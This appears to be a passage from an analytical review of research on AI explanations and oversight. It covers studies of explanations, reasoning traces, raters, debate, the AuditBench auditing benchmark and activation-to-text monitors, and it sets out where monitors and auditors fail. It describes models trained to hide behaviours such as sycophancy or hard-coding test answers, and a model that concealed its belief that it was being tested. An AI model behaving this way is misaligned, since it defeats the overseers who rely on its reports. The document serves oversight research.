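The average improves because 950 of the 1,000 answers are right and explanations make people reject fewer of them, while the 50 wrong answers have little effect. At these rates, explanations raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 29% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer would score even higher, at 95%, while catching no errors. As the AI improves, average accuracy depends more on how often people agree with it and becomes a worse measure of oversight.

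Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, explanations lead people to accept about 105 more right answers and between two and three more wrong ones. The explanations therefore do more harm than good only if accepting one wrong answer is worse than needlessly rejecting about 45 right ones. That is clearly not the case for trivia questions, but it could be for an overseer deciding whether to run code that might disable a safeguard. This is an inference from Kim's numbers to a setting she did not study, but it is why safety may depend on the share of errors caught rather than on average accuracy.

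Assuming constant rates probably overstates the overseer's ability to catch errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for a target letter using boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. If readers of a 95% accurate chatbot respond the same way, average accuracy would rise further, but they would catch fewer errors than the table shows.

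### How far the results carry

Theta's 50% accuracy let the researchers measure responses to right and wrong answers equally well, but it is far from normal use. Participants saw one fixed reply, could not continue the conversation, and never learned whether they had answered correctly. Most people get the questions wrong, so the results may not apply where readers know enough to engage with an explanation. This limit matters less for scalable oversight, where the task is by definition beyond the overseer's expertise, though trivia and advanced technical work are hard in different ways.

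The replies in both experiments are also old, from July 2023 and the summer of 2024. Newer models could make explanations either more or less useful. If these models contradict themselves less often when wrong, readers lose one of the few cues that helped.

A later experiment without some of these limits had much the same result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the AI more often than predictions alone did, but explanations did not improve people's accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions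 rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that it was right on 60%. People who saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answers. They also recovered from its errors more often, replacing a wrong answer with the right one 47.5% of the time instead of 27.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake. But the gain is large, and it conflicts with the earlier LSAT experiment, in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike.

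One possible reason, which Cohen and colleagues did not test, is that a researcher crafted the bad arguments for the earlier experiment, whereas ChatGPT-5 generated the later ones to support its own wrong answers. Readers with the question in front of them could check each step against the text. When Cohen and colleagues reused the earlier, human-written explanations, people recovered from 36.2% of errors.

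The advantage did not extend to puzzles made of abstract shapes. On these, people who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors. This was the lowest rate among the four kinds of AI help, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate study of 27 people on the same kind of puzzle, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

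## Tests closer to AI oversight: weaker judges, raters and auditors

The most serious objection to using Kim's results as a guide to AI oversight is that her participants were mostly lay people who spent one short session with an unfamiliar system. Safety teams give interpretability tools to specialists, who can spend weeks on one model, and to automated monitors, which don't get bored and skip checks. If people overrely on AI because checking takes effort, as the maze studies suggest, specialists and monitors should both do better than Kim's participants.

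Specialists can also test an explanation by changing a model's input or internal activity. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, accept that simplified pictures of a model's internals can be valuable for analysis and debugging. But they object to offering these pictures to users as explanations, because people can mistake a researcher's labels for the model's own concepts. Specialists could make this mistake too, though they have better ways to discover it.

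Expertise alone is not enough to prevent overreliance on AI. The physicians in the skin disease study gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI, and automation bias affects experts as well as novices. But those physicians were not inspecting a model either. Several newer experiments, none of them Kim's, come closer to oversight. Kim draws no conclusions about auditing from her own work, so any connection between these experiments and her findings is an inference.

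### Judges who cannot solve the problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. Most of the graduates could not work out the answers for themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

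Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the working text a model writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw justifications that a different model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it. A trace is part of how the model arrives at its answer, but it may not describe the underlying computation correctly.

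| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The appendix gives slightly different accuracy figures, such as 57.5% for summaries, which fit the acceptance rates better.

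Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their data support when they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised accuracy as much as two-sided arguments did. With a trace, people accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones. With two-sided arguments, they accepted 7.3 points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones.

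"False trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. The paper nonetheless describes traces as increasing false trust.

The significance tests compare the two-sided group with each of the other groups. People who saw two-sided arguments were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), but no more accurate than people who saw traces (p = .933). They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided arguments (p = .017), but not significantly fewer than people who saw traces (p = .139) or only the answer (p = .156). The study therefore does not establish that two-sided arguments help people catch more errors than the answer alone. Even the significant results are tentative, because the groups were small and there were 15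 comparisons.

An overseer might still prefer the two-sided arguments if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. If the point estimates held for an AI that gave 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, people shown two-sided arguments would catch about 27 of the errors, compared with about 23 for people shown traces, but would also reject about 69 more right answers.

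Participants' ratings of the traces suggest what went wrong. People called 56.5% of traces helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, and they accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with those traces. The published rates imply that only about 55% of those answers were right, compared with about 44% of the answers whose traces people called unhelpful. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a weak sign that the answer was right, but people reacted as though it were a much stronger one.

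People rated the one-sided arguments helpful far more often (83.0%), even though another model had written them after the fact. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its usefulness. The one-sided arguments did well on plausibility but poorly on usefulness.

This experiment bears on whether explanations look different when the output is wrong and whether the overseer acts on the difference. The results are mildly encouraging for scalable oversight. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with two-sided arguments. But these subgroups are small, and 59% accuracy is far from dependable.

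### How faithful reasoning traces are

Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces failed the first condition, faithfulness, and others in which a trace could be wrong even when the answer was right.

The problem may be getting worse with newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to catch problems by reading it. Neither finding is a direct measure of faithfulness, since a trace can be accurate but leave out the important part. That omission would still mislead an overseer judging the model's motives.

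This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment on exam problems. DeepSeek R1 wrote long traces in which it often reconsidered and rechecked its steps. A newer model that did more of the work internally and wrote less of it down could produce a trace that reads better and contains fewer signs of error.

### Raters with AI help

Developers pay raters to check a model's outputs, and use the ratings to train and evaluate models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested AI help with this checking. Raters recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's model Gemini. To help them, the team built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes its reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common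 verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as a measure of confidence.

Over 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using human ratings for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

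The team then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

This is because the effect of the assistance depended on whether the fact-checker's verdict was right. When it was right, raters scored 71.3% unaided, 79.3% with quotations, and 86% with the reasoning and verdicts as well. When it was wrong, raters scored 61.5% unaided and 64.0% with quotations, which could be chance, and those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the two unaided figures average to about 67%, not the 69.3%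 reported overall.

The fact-checker's written reasoning is a justification, and it had the same effect as ChatGPT's justifications in Kim's experiment. Plain evidence did better, which agrees with her result on sources. But few of Kim's participants opened a source, whereas DeepMind's raters had the quotations in front of them. Her participants also always saw the AI's answer, while raters who got only quotations had no AI verdict to defer to. Search results without the selected quotations made no measurable difference, perhaps because raters still had to find the relevant passage.

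These results concern the same two conditions as the exam problems. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the written reasoning was faithful, but faithfulness matters less when a rater is checking a single sentence.

A later round of the same study helps answer the objection about inexperienced users. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer gave a detectable benefit (p = .647). Showing raters the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided (p = .004). Practice had made raters better at the task, but persuasive justifications could still mislead them. The raters were online workers, not professional fact-checkers, so this is evidence about practice more than expertise.

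Before the raters improved, help from quotations had also made the whole system perform better. With several raters voting on each difficult sentence, people and AI together reached 91.3%. This gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that simply combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. The AI was wrong and the human right in only 8.9% of cases, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points.

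### A debate judged by people

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that flaws in an argument are easier to point out than to hide. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version with another group of raters, who saw two complete write-ups from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

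Raters who saw arguments for both sides did about as well as unaided ones, both when the fact-checker's usual verdict was right and when it was wrong. They did significantly worse than raters who saw only search results and quotations (p = .003). Presenting both sides removed the overreliance that a single write-up caused, but also removed the write-up's benefit. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

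That is a weak test of debate in general. Each side wrote only once, so neither had a chance to point out the other's errors. The raters could also look things up themselves, whereas Jain and colleagues note that earlier experiments found debate useful only when the debaters knew things the judge did not. Debate also depends on the third condition, since two equally convincing write-ups don't help the judge decide between them.

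### Auditors with interpretability tools

An auditor looks for problems in a model without knowing in advance what they are. Amodei has this use in mind for interpretability, and the objection about specialists and automated systems is strongest here.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hard-coded answers to programming tests as complete solutions. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

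Each audit was repeatable, so the team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. This let them measure how much each tool added, which the blue-team exercise described by Amodei did not show. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The best tools did not use the model's internals. The most successful one had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which can bring out content it has learned not to produce in conversation. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time and returned all the results to the agent, which succeeded in 58.0% of audits. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

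Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They hardly changed the rate on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confessing. On models given the stronger kind, the tools did worse than chat by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

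Some individual results were much better. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features with readable labels, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe the activity in words. Two of the text-only tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

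#### Good evidence, poor audits

Sheshadri and colleagues also separately checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this measure often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Sometimes the agent did not use a tool it had, and in two thirds of the audits where it could ask for raw text completions, it never did. In other cases it had the right evidence but misread it. For a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Another model became far more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

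The third problem was distraction. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued the false leads. Agents that read summaries of automated tests questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

These failures occur at different links in the chain. Misreading a feature is a failure to understand the explanation, and leaving a tool unused is a failure to act. A confession that appears whether or not the misbehaviour is real does not help the auditor determine whether it is. Using an automated auditor instead of a person therefore did not remove the difficulties that Kim found in people, though the resemblance is an inference and the causes may be quite different.

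The benchmark may understate what better auditors could do. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark could also overstate how well the tools would work on real problems, since deliberately planted behaviours may leave clearer internal traces than ones that emerge by accident. Because all 56 models had something to find, an auditor that makes ten accusations about every model can score well without being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

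### Monitors that put internal activity into words

A newer tool has given better results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two models trained together. One turns a snapshot of a target model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

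A description does not have to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness or readability, so a misleading sentence could in principle serve as a code that the second model has learned to interpret. They therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, and found that descriptions became more informative over training.

During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agents with the tool also beat the comparison methods on an automated auditing benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. This is the best evidence here for the specialists' side because it covers the whole chain from reading internal activity to reaching a conclusion. It also concerns information that a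 written reasoning trace would have missed.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same update describes the team's broader shift from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully towards research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

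Reliability is a demanding standard for a monitor because serious misbehaviour should be rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million contain it, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The monitor would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A person or another AI system would then have to read the monitor's descriptions and decide which alarms to believe.
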